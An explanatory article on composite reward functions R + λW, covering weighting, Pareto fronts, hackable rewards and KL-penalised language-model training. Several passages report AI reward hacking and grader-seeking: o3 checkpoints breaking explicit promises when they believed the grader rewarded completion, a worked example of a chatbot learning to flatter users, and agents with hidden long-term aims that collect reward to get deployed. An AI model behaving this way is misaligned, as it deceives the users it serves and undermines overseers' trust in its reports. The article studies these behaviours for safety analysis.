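# Composite utility functions: agents that combine a reward term with an additional objective

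## Rewards, goals and utility functions that add them together

A composite utility function combines a reward term with at least one other objective. Its simplest form is U = R + λW, where R is the reward term, W is the additional objective, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much one unit of W is worth in units of R. Engineers use such sums as training signals, for instance to get a robot to finish its job without damaging the room. Theorists also use them to describe agents that care about something in addition to reward.

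A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An act can often lead to several outcomes, so decision theorists compare acts by expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying each outcome's utility by the probability that the act brings it about and adding up the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory's basic advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Most decision theorists today take the numbers to represent preferences rather than amounts of pleasure or money. On this reading, a robot can have a utility function without feeling anything or running code that computes the function, as long as its choices fit it.

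### A cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The definitions here use a simplified version of this example with invented numbers.

The robot's reward signal is one point for each item of litter it puts in the bin. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from such a signal by trial and error. Its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of moments when the agent must decide, states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards (Puterman and Chan, 2021). For the robot, a state records where it stands, which items are still on the floor and whether the side table is upright. Its actions are to move, grip and drop. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after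 each action. For example, squeezing past the side table might tip it over half the time. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Suppose that a quick policy squeezes past the table, knocking it over, and collects 10 pieces of litter in a shift, while a careful policy goes round the table and collects 8. The reward counts only litter, so the quick policy scores higher. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that an objective about one aspect of a large environment may implicitly make the agent indifferent to everything else, so that it will accept a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

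The designer therefore adds a second term, λW, where W is 1 if the table is standing at the end of the shift and 0 otherwise. Setting λ to 6 makes an upright table worth six items of litter. The quick policy now has an equal chance of scoring 16 (ten items and a standing table) or 10 (ten items and a fallen one), so its expected utility is 13. The careful policy is certain to score 8 + 6 = 14, which is higher.

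In this example, W is a fact about the world. It could instead be a bonus, such as extra points for entering a room the robot has never visited, or a penalty, in which case the sum is usually written R − λW with λ positive. It could also be a second reward from a separate source, such as a score from the office staff for how little the robot got in their way. These kinds overlap. For example, a penalty of 6 for a fallen table and a bonus of 6 for a standing one, each applied once at the end of the shift, always differ by 6 points, so a robot that maximises one sum will behave just like a robot that maximises the other.

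### Changes to U that matter and changes that do not

The reason is a general property of expected utility. Multiplying every utility by a number a and adding a constant b does the same to the expected utility of every act. The ranking of acts therefore stays the same if a is positive and reverses if a is negative. Two more policies make the reversal easier to see: an idle robot that stays in its dock, and a wrecking robot that tips the table over and collects nothing.

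| Policy | Expected R | Expected W | U = R + 6W | 3U + 5 | −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 0.5 | 13 | 44 | −13 |
| Careful | 8 | 1 | 14 | 47 | −14 |
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 6 | 23 | −6 |
| Wrecking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that maximises 3U + 5 still chooses the careful policy, but one that maximises −U chooses wrecking, the policy that U ranks last of the four.

Only this family of changes is harmless. Other changes can alter an agent's choice even when they keep the outcomes in the same order, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A walker thinks rain is 60% likely and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. If the utilities are 10 for being dry and unencumbered, 5 for being dry but carrying the umbrella, and 0 for being wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the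 ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The choice depends on the distances between the utilities, so any change that stretches some distances more than others can alter it.

Scaling preserves the robot's preferences only if it applies to the whole of U. If the designer starts measuring litter in grams but leaves λ at 6, only R grows, and the robot has a different utility function in which the table hardly counts.

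The designer has to add the constant once per outcome, because a constant added at every step adds up to more over a long task than over a short one. Suppose the quick policy takes 20 steps and the careful one takes 40, and the designer subtracts 0.1 points per step. The quick policy's score falls to 11 and the careful one's to 10, so the robot goes back to squeezing past the table.

### What the sum takes for granted

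A designer who writes R + 6W commits to a rate of exchange between the two terms. Under this function, seven extra items of litter justify a fallen table, so a designer who thinks no amount of litter would justify it has written the wrong function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about utilities in general. There may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, but assigning a number to each forces an answer.

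In reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) sets out to specify the requirements goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than calling it simply true or false. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from those requirements that a single reward function cannot encode goals that are incomparable or share no common measure.

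*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that an agent's preferences can satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and depend only on the current state, yet still not correspond to any plain sum of rewards over time. In general, representing these preferences also requires a second signal that multiplies later rewards. A plain sum is enough only when the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom.

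The same work notes that the reward hypothesis is trivially true in one sense. If the goal is only to produce one fixed behaviour, the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the desired action and −1 whenever it does anything else. A reward of this kind, with no term for litter or tables, could produce the careful robot's route. Someone watching the robot therefore cannot tell which reward produced its behaviour, let alone what the robot is trying to achieve.

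### The designer's sum and the agent's own

So far we have assumed that the robot maximises U. In practice somebody has to train it, and the obvious way is to use reinforcement learning with R + 6W as the reward. People then tend to say that the robot's utility function is R + 6W. This confuses a claim about the training signal with a claim about what the finished robot values. The designer can check only the first claim in the code.

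*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known argument for distinguishing an agent's rewards from its goals. It concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. When a robot receives points for binning an item, the algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the binning, perhaps something like "litter in view, so reach for it". The network develops a desire for points only if thoughts about points were already helping to steer the action. By Turner's test, an agent is really after reward if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

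One reply is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that want it. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that coincides with it. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but they effectively require the agent to try every action in every state, which no robot in a real office will do.

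This argument seems right, but it shows only that rewarding an agent with R + 6W does not guarantee an agent that values R + 6W, not what kind of agent training will produce. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet worked out how starting from a pretrained language model would change his analysis. That gap matters because a language model has usually been trained on a good deal of text about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins.

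Planning systems, which use a learned model of the world to predict the results of their actions, differ in having goal seeking built in. Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that their goal is still generally not the reward signal. The learning rule edits the agent's desires whenever a reward differs from the agent's prediction. Once some concept predicts the reward well, the errors vanish and the editing stops, which favours whichever such concept the agent learned first. Byrnes's example is a child who learns early that candy is good and later learns that certain neural signals predict the same pleasure. The later fact adds little desire because no error remains to drive the learning. By the same reasoning, a robot that first connects its points with a standing table may never come to care about the camera that does the scoring. Byrnes treats this as one consideration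 among several and thinks that some desire for reward could well form alongside other desires.

Training on R + 6W might produce any of three robots. The first cares about both litter and furniture, and trades them off at roughly the intended rate. The second has learned to swing wide around that table but doesn't care about furniture. The third cares about its score. All three take the same route and collect the same points in the training office. In a different office, with a glass lamp on the floor and no camera, only the first robot has a reason to go round the lamp.

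Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, work through a case of this sort with a composite reward. A coding agent's reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a network trained to grade outputs. They ask which motivations would lead to behaviour that training reinforces most, and find three groups that do about equally well:

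- The agent may seek reward, or something causally close to it, such as its own continued influence after training.
- It may have some long-term aim and collect reward because that gets it deployed, where it can pursue the aim.
- It may have a patchwork of narrower motivations, one for passing tests and one for pleasing the reward model, say, whose weights happen to add up to high-reward behaviour.

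Only the patchwork looks much like R + λW inside the agent, and even there a motivation may be active in some contexts and absent in others. Which group training produces depends on things other than reward, such as what the model learned before reinforcement learning and how simple each motivation is to represent. The motivations the developer intended are usually not among the best rewarded, because real reward signals have flaws that an agent can exploit. But current models seldom get near the maximum reward, so Mallen and Shlegeris do not conclude that training will favor other motivations over the intended ones.

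There is now some direct evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards doing what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length. As with the three robots, a model that does what its developers intend and one that does what the grader rewards behave identically as long as grader and developers agree. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed by fine-tuning two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

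A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose over training, but the size of the increase varied between evaluations.

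These versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the figures are weak evidence of how a released model behaves. They do count against reading Turner's argument as a forecast that trained systems will ignore the grader. If someone added W to a training signal, a model of this kind would respect W where it believed a grader was scoring W, and might disregard it elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their measure cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other objective.

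## How the weight on each term decides which outcome is chosen

Whatever training does to an agent's motives, a designer who writes R + λW has to pick a value for λ. The effects of that choice are easiest to see in an agent that really does maximise the sum, so take the cleaning robot to be one. It has ten minutes left in its shift and can spend them on litter, on watering the office plants, or on a round that includes both. R is now the number of items it bins and W the number of plants it waters, so each outcome is a pair (R, W):

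- A = (10, 0): the robot only picks up litter.
- B = (6, 5): it makes a mixed round and waters plants that it passes anyway.
- C = (0, 10): it only waters plants.

A scores 10 at any weight, B scores 6 + 5λ and C scores 10λ. B's score equals A's at λ = 0.8, and C's equals B's at λ = 1.2.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 8.50 | 5.0 | A |
| 0.79 | 10 | 9.95 | 7.9 | A |
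| 0.81 | 10 | 10.05 | 8.1 | B |
| 1.00 | 10 | 11.00 | 10.0 | B |
| 1.19 | 10 | 11.95 | 11.9 | B |
| 1.21 | 10 | 12.05 | 12.1 | C |

Raising λ from 0.50 to 0.79 does not change what the robot does. Raising it from 0.79 to 0.81 makes the robot pick up four fewer items of litter and water five more plants. Someone who tunes λ by trial will therefore see no effect over long stretches, then a jump. The total score does not signal the jump beforehand, because A and B have the same total at the switch. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the general pattern. Each policy's weighted score is a linear function of the weights, so the best available score is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. That edge is continuous, with a kink wherever the best policy changes.

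### Outcomes that no weight selects

If the plants stand at the far end of the building, a mixed round wastes time on walking and achieves only D = (4, 5) instead of B. D beats A only if λ is above 1.2, and it beats C only if λ is below 0.8, so no weight selects it. It comes closest at λ = 1, where it scores 9 and A and C each score 10.

D is not obviously a bad outcome, though, since A leaves all the plants dry and C leaves all the litter on the floor. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no available outcome is better in one respect without being worse in another, and call the set of such outcomes the Pareto front. A, C and D are all on the front. Maximising a sum with strictly positive weights always leads to a point on the front, because any outcome that was better on one term and no worse on the other would have a higher total. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement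 Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) restates this classical result. The converse does not hold, since D is on the front but no strictly positive weights lead to it.

On a graph with R on one axis and W on the other, all points with the same total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ. Maximising the total means sliding this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an available point. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses this picture, with a hyperplane in place of the line, to explain why fixed weights recover only the convex parts of a Pareto front, the parts that bulge outwards. D sits in a dent, on the inner side of the straight line from A to C, which passes through (5, 5), so the sliding line always touches A or C last.

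Concave regions of the Pareto front cause problems in practice as well as in theory. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested several methods on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure with a concave front. In this standard problem, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. A learner that maximised weighted sums failed to approximate the front even with 11 different weight settings. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the objectives separate while it learns, found all but one of the solutions. It converged after 60,000 steps, while the weighted-sum learner needed 150,000.

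A curved scoring rule can in theory select outcomes that lie in a dent, but it may be hard to train with. The same experiment included the Chebyshev function, which judges an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, and it also left considerable gaps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried a rule that mainly pushes the agent to improve whichever objective is doing worst. One variant made the training signal so noisy that the algorithm's usual safeguard against large updates could not control the noise.

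How much losing D matters depends on whether the designer cares only about averages. A robot that tosses a coin at the start of each shift to choose between A and C averages (5, 5), which beats D on litter and equals it on plants. Over many shifts, a designer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the general point that whether some scoring rule can reach every Pareto-optimal policy depends on the rule and on the shape of the attainable set. But an office manager may want some litter binned and some plants watered every day, which the coin toss never achieves. Ranking each outcome by the worse of its two scores would achieve this by selecting D, which would score 4, while A and C would each score 0.

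### Why the number λ can mislead

The effect of a given λ depends on the units used to measure each term, as with the litter measured in grams. Setting λ to 1 therefore does not necessarily make the two terms equally important.

Even with sensible units, a term affects the choice only by how much it differs between the available options. If every possible round waters between 7 and 7.1 plants, W with a weight of 10 makes up most of each total but changes the gap between any two rounds by at most one point. This matters especially in reinforcement learning, where the algorithm compares attempts the agent has actually made. If a term hardly varies across those attempts, it has little effect on what the agent learns, even with a large weight.

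*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, language models that look things up before they answer, on the quality of the final answer plus a bonus of 0.25 times a measure of progress in finding the right documents. Both measures run from 0 to 1, so the bonus can add at most 0.25, and a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But the bonus can reverse the order of answers that are closer in quality. For example, an answer of quality 0.5 with full retrieval progress totals 0.75 and beats an answer of quality 0.7 with none. When all the attempts at a question get the same answer score, the bonus supplies the whole learning signal despite its smaller weight. Before training with the combined reward, the researchers applied several coefficients to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each one reversed the order of two answers, which is a better guide to a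 term's influence than the coefficient itself.

An obvious remedy is to put both terms on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its range. The weight then depends on which outcomes the designer included when measuring the range. With A, B and C, both terms run from 0 to 10, and equal weights on the rescaled terms select B. Now add an outcome E = (0, −30), in which the robot floods thirty plants. No sensible robot would choose E, but it stretches the range of W from 10 to 40. One unit of W now counts for a quarter of a unit of R, and the robot switches from B to A. (Language-model training raises its own version of this problem, in "Training language models on several rewards at once".)

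The range also limits how much damage a second term can do. If the robot prefers one outcome to another because of W, the preferred outcome can be worse on R by at most λ times the range of W. With λ = 0.1 and a range of 10, the robot never leaves more than one extra item of litter in the office for the sake of the plants. If W has no upper bound, there is no such limit, and any positive weight can be too much. Even with λ = 0.001, if the robot finds a way to hire contractors and have 20,000 plants watered, it gains 20 points, twice what it can earn from a full round of litter collection. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a one-in-a-thousand chance of watering 20 million plants is worth as much as watering 20,000 for certain. A weight that looked negligible when the designer tested a less capable robot can therefore determine what a more capable one does.

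### Diminishing returns

Both A and C are extreme, and the plain sum tends to favour such outcomes. Suppose the robot takes one minute per item of litter and one per plant, loses no time in between, and can divide its ten minutes as it likes. Then any split with R + W = 10 is possible. At λ = 0.99 the robot spends all ten minutes on litter, and at λ = 1.01 it spends them all on plants.

If each further item instead adds less than the one before, a small error in the weight has only a small effect. Suppose the robot maximises √R + λ√W. At the best split, another minute on litter adds as much utility as another minute on plants, which gives R = 10/(1 + λ²). At λ = 0.99 the robot bins 5.05 items of litter and waters 4.95 plants, and at λ = 1.01 the figures swap.

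Taking square roots also lets D win. At λ = 1, D scores about 4.24, while A and C each score about 3.16. A coin toss between A and C no longer matches D, because either result scores only about 3.16. D wins for every weight from about 0.52 to 2.16.

The set of available outcomes can also lead an agent to compromise. If the available outcomes are those with R² + W² ≤ 100, then giving up a little litter near the litter-only extreme lets the robot water many more plants, and even the plain sum R + W selects a balanced outcome, about 7.1 of each. A designer therefore can't infer from an agent's moderate behavior that its utility function has diminishing returns, and the agent may move to an extreme as soon as its options change.

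Diminishing returns are hard to build into a reward that depends only on the current state and action, which reinforcement learning researchers call Markovian. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if two such rewards order all possible histories in the same way, their totals can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. (The proof assumes that the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay, is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice.) So no reward per item can turn a total of R into √R in general. The tenth item would have to be worth less than the first, and the reward can't depend on the number of earlier items unless the state includes it. The designer can add a running count to the state, but this makes the learning problem larger.

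### Terms with a weight of zero

Reward functions leave out most things that people care about, which amounts to giving those things a weight of zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens to the things left out. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so raising one leaves less for the others. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

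Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the optimisation would not yet have settled. The previous section mentioned the worry that a narrow objective makes an agent indifferent to everything else. When attributes compete for resources, that indifference is enough to drive the omitted ones to their minimum.

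One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of the four attributes can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The total value to the designer may well rise early in the optimisation, and it falls only as the system continues.

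Giving even partial weight to the neglected pair, diversity and well-being, raises the true total considerably. The total is about 15.5 when they are weighted at a tenth of the other two terms, and about 19 when they are weighted at half. Partial weights help here because the limit on resources is curved. When all trade-offs are straight lines, as with the ten divisible minutes, plants get the same amount of attention at a weight of 0.9 as at zero.

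The second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. This means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns, rising costs or both can produce this condition. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The recommender with a floor of zero doesn't meet the second condition, so it loses only about six points.

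These assumptions are reasonable for an agent that controls a budget, but less reasonable for one that picks up litter in an otherwise untouched building. When two attributes do not compete, optimizing one does not reduce the other. The model also assumes that the robot increases its objective as far as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can avoid the loss by revising the objective as the world changes, each time including the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. This works if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up.

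*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) establishes conditions under which nearly every fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because doing serious harm takes competence. The true reward in the paper always lies between −1 and 1, so bounding it does not remove the danger. The agent's objective can combine several elements, such as passed tests and human ratings, so an extra term helps only as far as it carries enough information. The result depends heavily on the paper's model of possible outcomes, in which almost all are far worse than the present and a strong optimiser with a slightly wrong aim is likely to reach one of them. Someone who thinks most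 outcomes within an agent's reach are tolerable has less reason to accept the conclusion.

### Why a second term cannot merely break ties

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is rarely possible to guarantee that a second term will never conflict with the first. The paper calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other, and unhackable if no such change exists.

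The main result relies on a policy's expected total reward being linear in its visit counts. A policy has a visit count for each combination of state and action, which is the number of times the agent can expect to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The expected total reward is the sum, over all combinations, of the reward times the visit count. A policy that tosses a coin to choose which of two others to follow therefore has an expected total reward equal to the average of theirs.

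Two rewards can put policies in the same order but rank random mixtures of those policies differently. Suppose three policies earn totals of 10, 6 and 0 under the true reward, and 10, 4 and 0 under a proxy. The order is the same, and a coin toss between the best and worst policies averages 5 under both rewards. But the middle policy ranks above the coin toss under the true reward and below it under the proxy. The rankings of all such mixtures match only if every policy falls at the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards.

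Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same value. Their abstract mentions only the second case, but a reward and a positive multiple of it are also unhackable. The result still holds if one considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

The result applies directly to R and R + λW. They can rank all policies identically only if W's expected total is a constant plus some multiple of R's, in which case W adds no new consideration. Any other W creates pairs of policies that R and R + λW rank in opposite orders, so it can't serve only to break ties. The designer often wants these reversals, since the robot was rewarded for plants so that it would give up some litter for them.

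The reversals may still be tiny. R and R + 0.1W rank the outcomes A, B and C in the same order. But if the robot chooses A 61% of the time and C otherwise, it averages (6.1, 3.9), which scores higher than B on R (6.1 to 6) and lower on R + 0.1W (6.49 to 6.5). Choosing B instead means the robot collects 0.1 fewer items of litter on average. The theorem concerns whether such reversals exist, and the designer can still limit their size through λ and the range of W.

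Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies can prevent cases where a higher reward means a worse result for the owner. In an example from the same work, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, and the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward that gives these rooms weights of 1, 1 and 0 is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. With weights of 1, 0 and 0 it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave out details as long as together they matter no more than any single detail that stays in. If the robot can make random choices, even the first reward is hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the reward and 1.5 for the owner, while one that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both.

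Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only conflict involves an elaborate policy that no training run would find. Showing that a pair is hackable therefore does not predict that hacking will occur. Experiments are needed to measure how often training produces the harmful policies.

### Whether one number is enough

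These results bear on a broader dispute about reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward, by which they meant a single number. They wrote that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover.

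In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that methods for lists of rewards are more general, because they also cover a single reward, which is a list with one entry. They pointed out that no linear weighting favours solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that a single number cannot represent a strict order of priority (see "Priorities and constraints in place of a weighted sum"). They also argued from biology that the exchange rate between food and water changes with an animal's condition, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one.

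The biological argument is the weakest of these, because a reward can depend on the state, and the state can include hunger. Later theorems give a firmer test of the three abilities that Silver and colleagues claimed for a single number. On the first, Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can rank all policies the same way as a rule for combining several rewards only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Ranking policies by their lowest score on any of the rewards is not equivalent to a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases. A Markovian reward also cannot, in general, represent caution about risk as it is usually modelled, by applying a curve with diminishing returns to the total reward.

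Trade-offs over time cause a different sort of failure. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, and its value falls by only a tenth with each day of delay. Adding up the two values gives 1.00 for playing for ever, 3.00 for working for ever, and 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow. The agent therefore plays today. It faces the same choice with the same numbers every day, so it ends up playing for ever, which is the plan it ranked lowest. Pitis proves that no Markovian reward can consistently combine objectives with different discount rates, though the problem disappears if the rates are equal.

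Defenders of a single reward have two good answers. First, whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state contains. If the state also records how much litter the robot has collected, or how long the agent has been playing, a single reward can express much of what the theorems rule out. Second, a reward for D alone would also produce D, although the designer would have to know in advance that D is the outcome to aim for. Skalse and Abate also require a reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training seldom finds the best one.

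The other answer comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Pitis restates. Suppose that each objective and the overall preference obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the overall preference is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. Then the overall utility must be a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities, with fixed weights. This is the best argument for composite utility functions of the form R + λW, and it is compatible with choosing D. An agent that maximises √R + √W obeys the axioms, but its utility from litter is the square root of the number of items, so a designer who used the number itself as the utility was mistaken.

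Ranking policies by their worst average score, by contrast, does violate the axioms. This rule ranks A and C equally, since both score 0, but ranks a coin toss between them higher, since it averages 5 on each term. The axiom of independence forbids that, because mixing two equally good options should not produce a better one. Bowling and colleagues note more generally that rewards with several dimensions gain their extra expressive power by breaking at least one of the axioms. The theoretical dispute is therefore largely about whether a goal that breaks them is mistaken or legitimate. Someone who wants each of two people to get a fair chance may well prefer the coin toss and see nothing irrational in it.

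Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical case that does not depend on the axioms. They compare an agent that maximises a single simple reward to the machine that turns everything into paperclips in a well-known thought experiment, and they expect explicit safety and ethics objectives to reduce the risk. But a list of objectives can leave things out just as a single one can, so the results on omitted attributes are a reason for caution. Their point about revision seems stronger. Designers will get the weights wrong at first, and an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly when someone corrects them. Separate scores also help designers see what went wrong. At λ = 1, a robot with a total of 10 may have binned ten items of litter or watered ten plants, and the designer cannot tell which from the total alone.

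## Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

In the cleaning robot's office, W counted watered plants. The second term that developers most often add when they train language models is not about the outside world at all. It measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from a reference policy, usually a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the typical objective for training from human feedback. In the notation used here, the aim is to maximise

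expected R − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference policy. R is the score from a reward model that developers have trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, so it is a proxy reward.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares each answer's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference policy. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the trained policy's answers and measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and about 2.3 if every answer the trained policy gives is ten times as likely as under the reference policy.

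### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, write q(y) for the reference policy's probability of answer y and p(y) for the trained policy's. The best choice of p turns out to be

p\*(y) = q(y) × exp(R(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of q(y) × exp(R(y)/λ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives R(y) = λ log(p\*(y)/q(y)) + λ log Z. Substituting this for R in the objective cancels q and leaves

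λ log Z − λ × KL(p ‖ p\*).

The first part does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the objective is highest when p equals p\*.

Z also cancels when we compare two answers. The ratio of their probabilities equals their ratio under the reference policy, multiplied by exp(difference in reward/λ), as *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, sets out. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a shaky business plan is sound. The reference policy gives an honest answer 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time, but the reward model scores the honest answer 1 and the flattering one 3.

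| λ | Probability of flattery | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

The chatbot hardly changes when λ is large and flatters nearly everyone when λ is small. The change is fast around λ = 0.44, but there is no jump like the one in the litter and plants example, because a mixture of honesty and flattery can maximise this sum. At λ = 0.435, always being honest and always flattering are each worth about 1.00, while choosing between them with a fair coin is worth about 1.30. This gain from mixing violates the axiom of independence, so the penalised objective ranks whole policies in a way that no fixed score for each answer could reproduce.

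Under this formula, for any λ, an answer that the reference policy never gives still has a probability of zero, and two answers with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities as under the reference policy.

### A Bayesian reading

Bayesian inference starts from prior probabilities and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that p\* has this form, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(R/λ) as the evidence. In the chatbot example, the prior odds are 99 to 1 against flattery. The reward model's preference counts as evidence for flattery of about 2.7 to 1 at λ = 2 and about 22,000 to 1 at λ = 0.2.

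Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. This is a problem because someone who asks for a story twice presumably doesn't want the same one. Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that a method that minimises a different divergence, and isn't equivalent to maximising a reward, gets comparable results, while maximising reward without any divergence term leads to degenerate text.

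The Bayesian interpretation of the penalty explains well why penalised models stay fluent and varied. It gives little help in choosing λ, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't protect against errors in the reward model, since a mistaken score for flattery shifts the odds of a response as much as a correct score would.

### What the penalty was for

In an early use on language models, the penalty served three purposes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to summarise articles and to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The penalty kept the output varied and kept the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It was also part of the task definition, because the human raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. (A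 sign bug from this project is covered in "Reversed signs and dummy objectives".)

Runs with the same λ sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments the researchers therefore adjusted λ during training to reach a chosen divergence, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. Ten nats is a large change, since a typical answer from the trained model is then about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Penalising divergence is closely related to setting a fixed limit on it, because with a suitable λ the penalised problem is the usual mathematical restatement of the problem with a limit.

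### How true reward rises and then falls

Developers hope that the reward model stays accurate for a policy near its reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as the policy moves away. Human judgments were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against a smaller reward model and tracked the large one's score.

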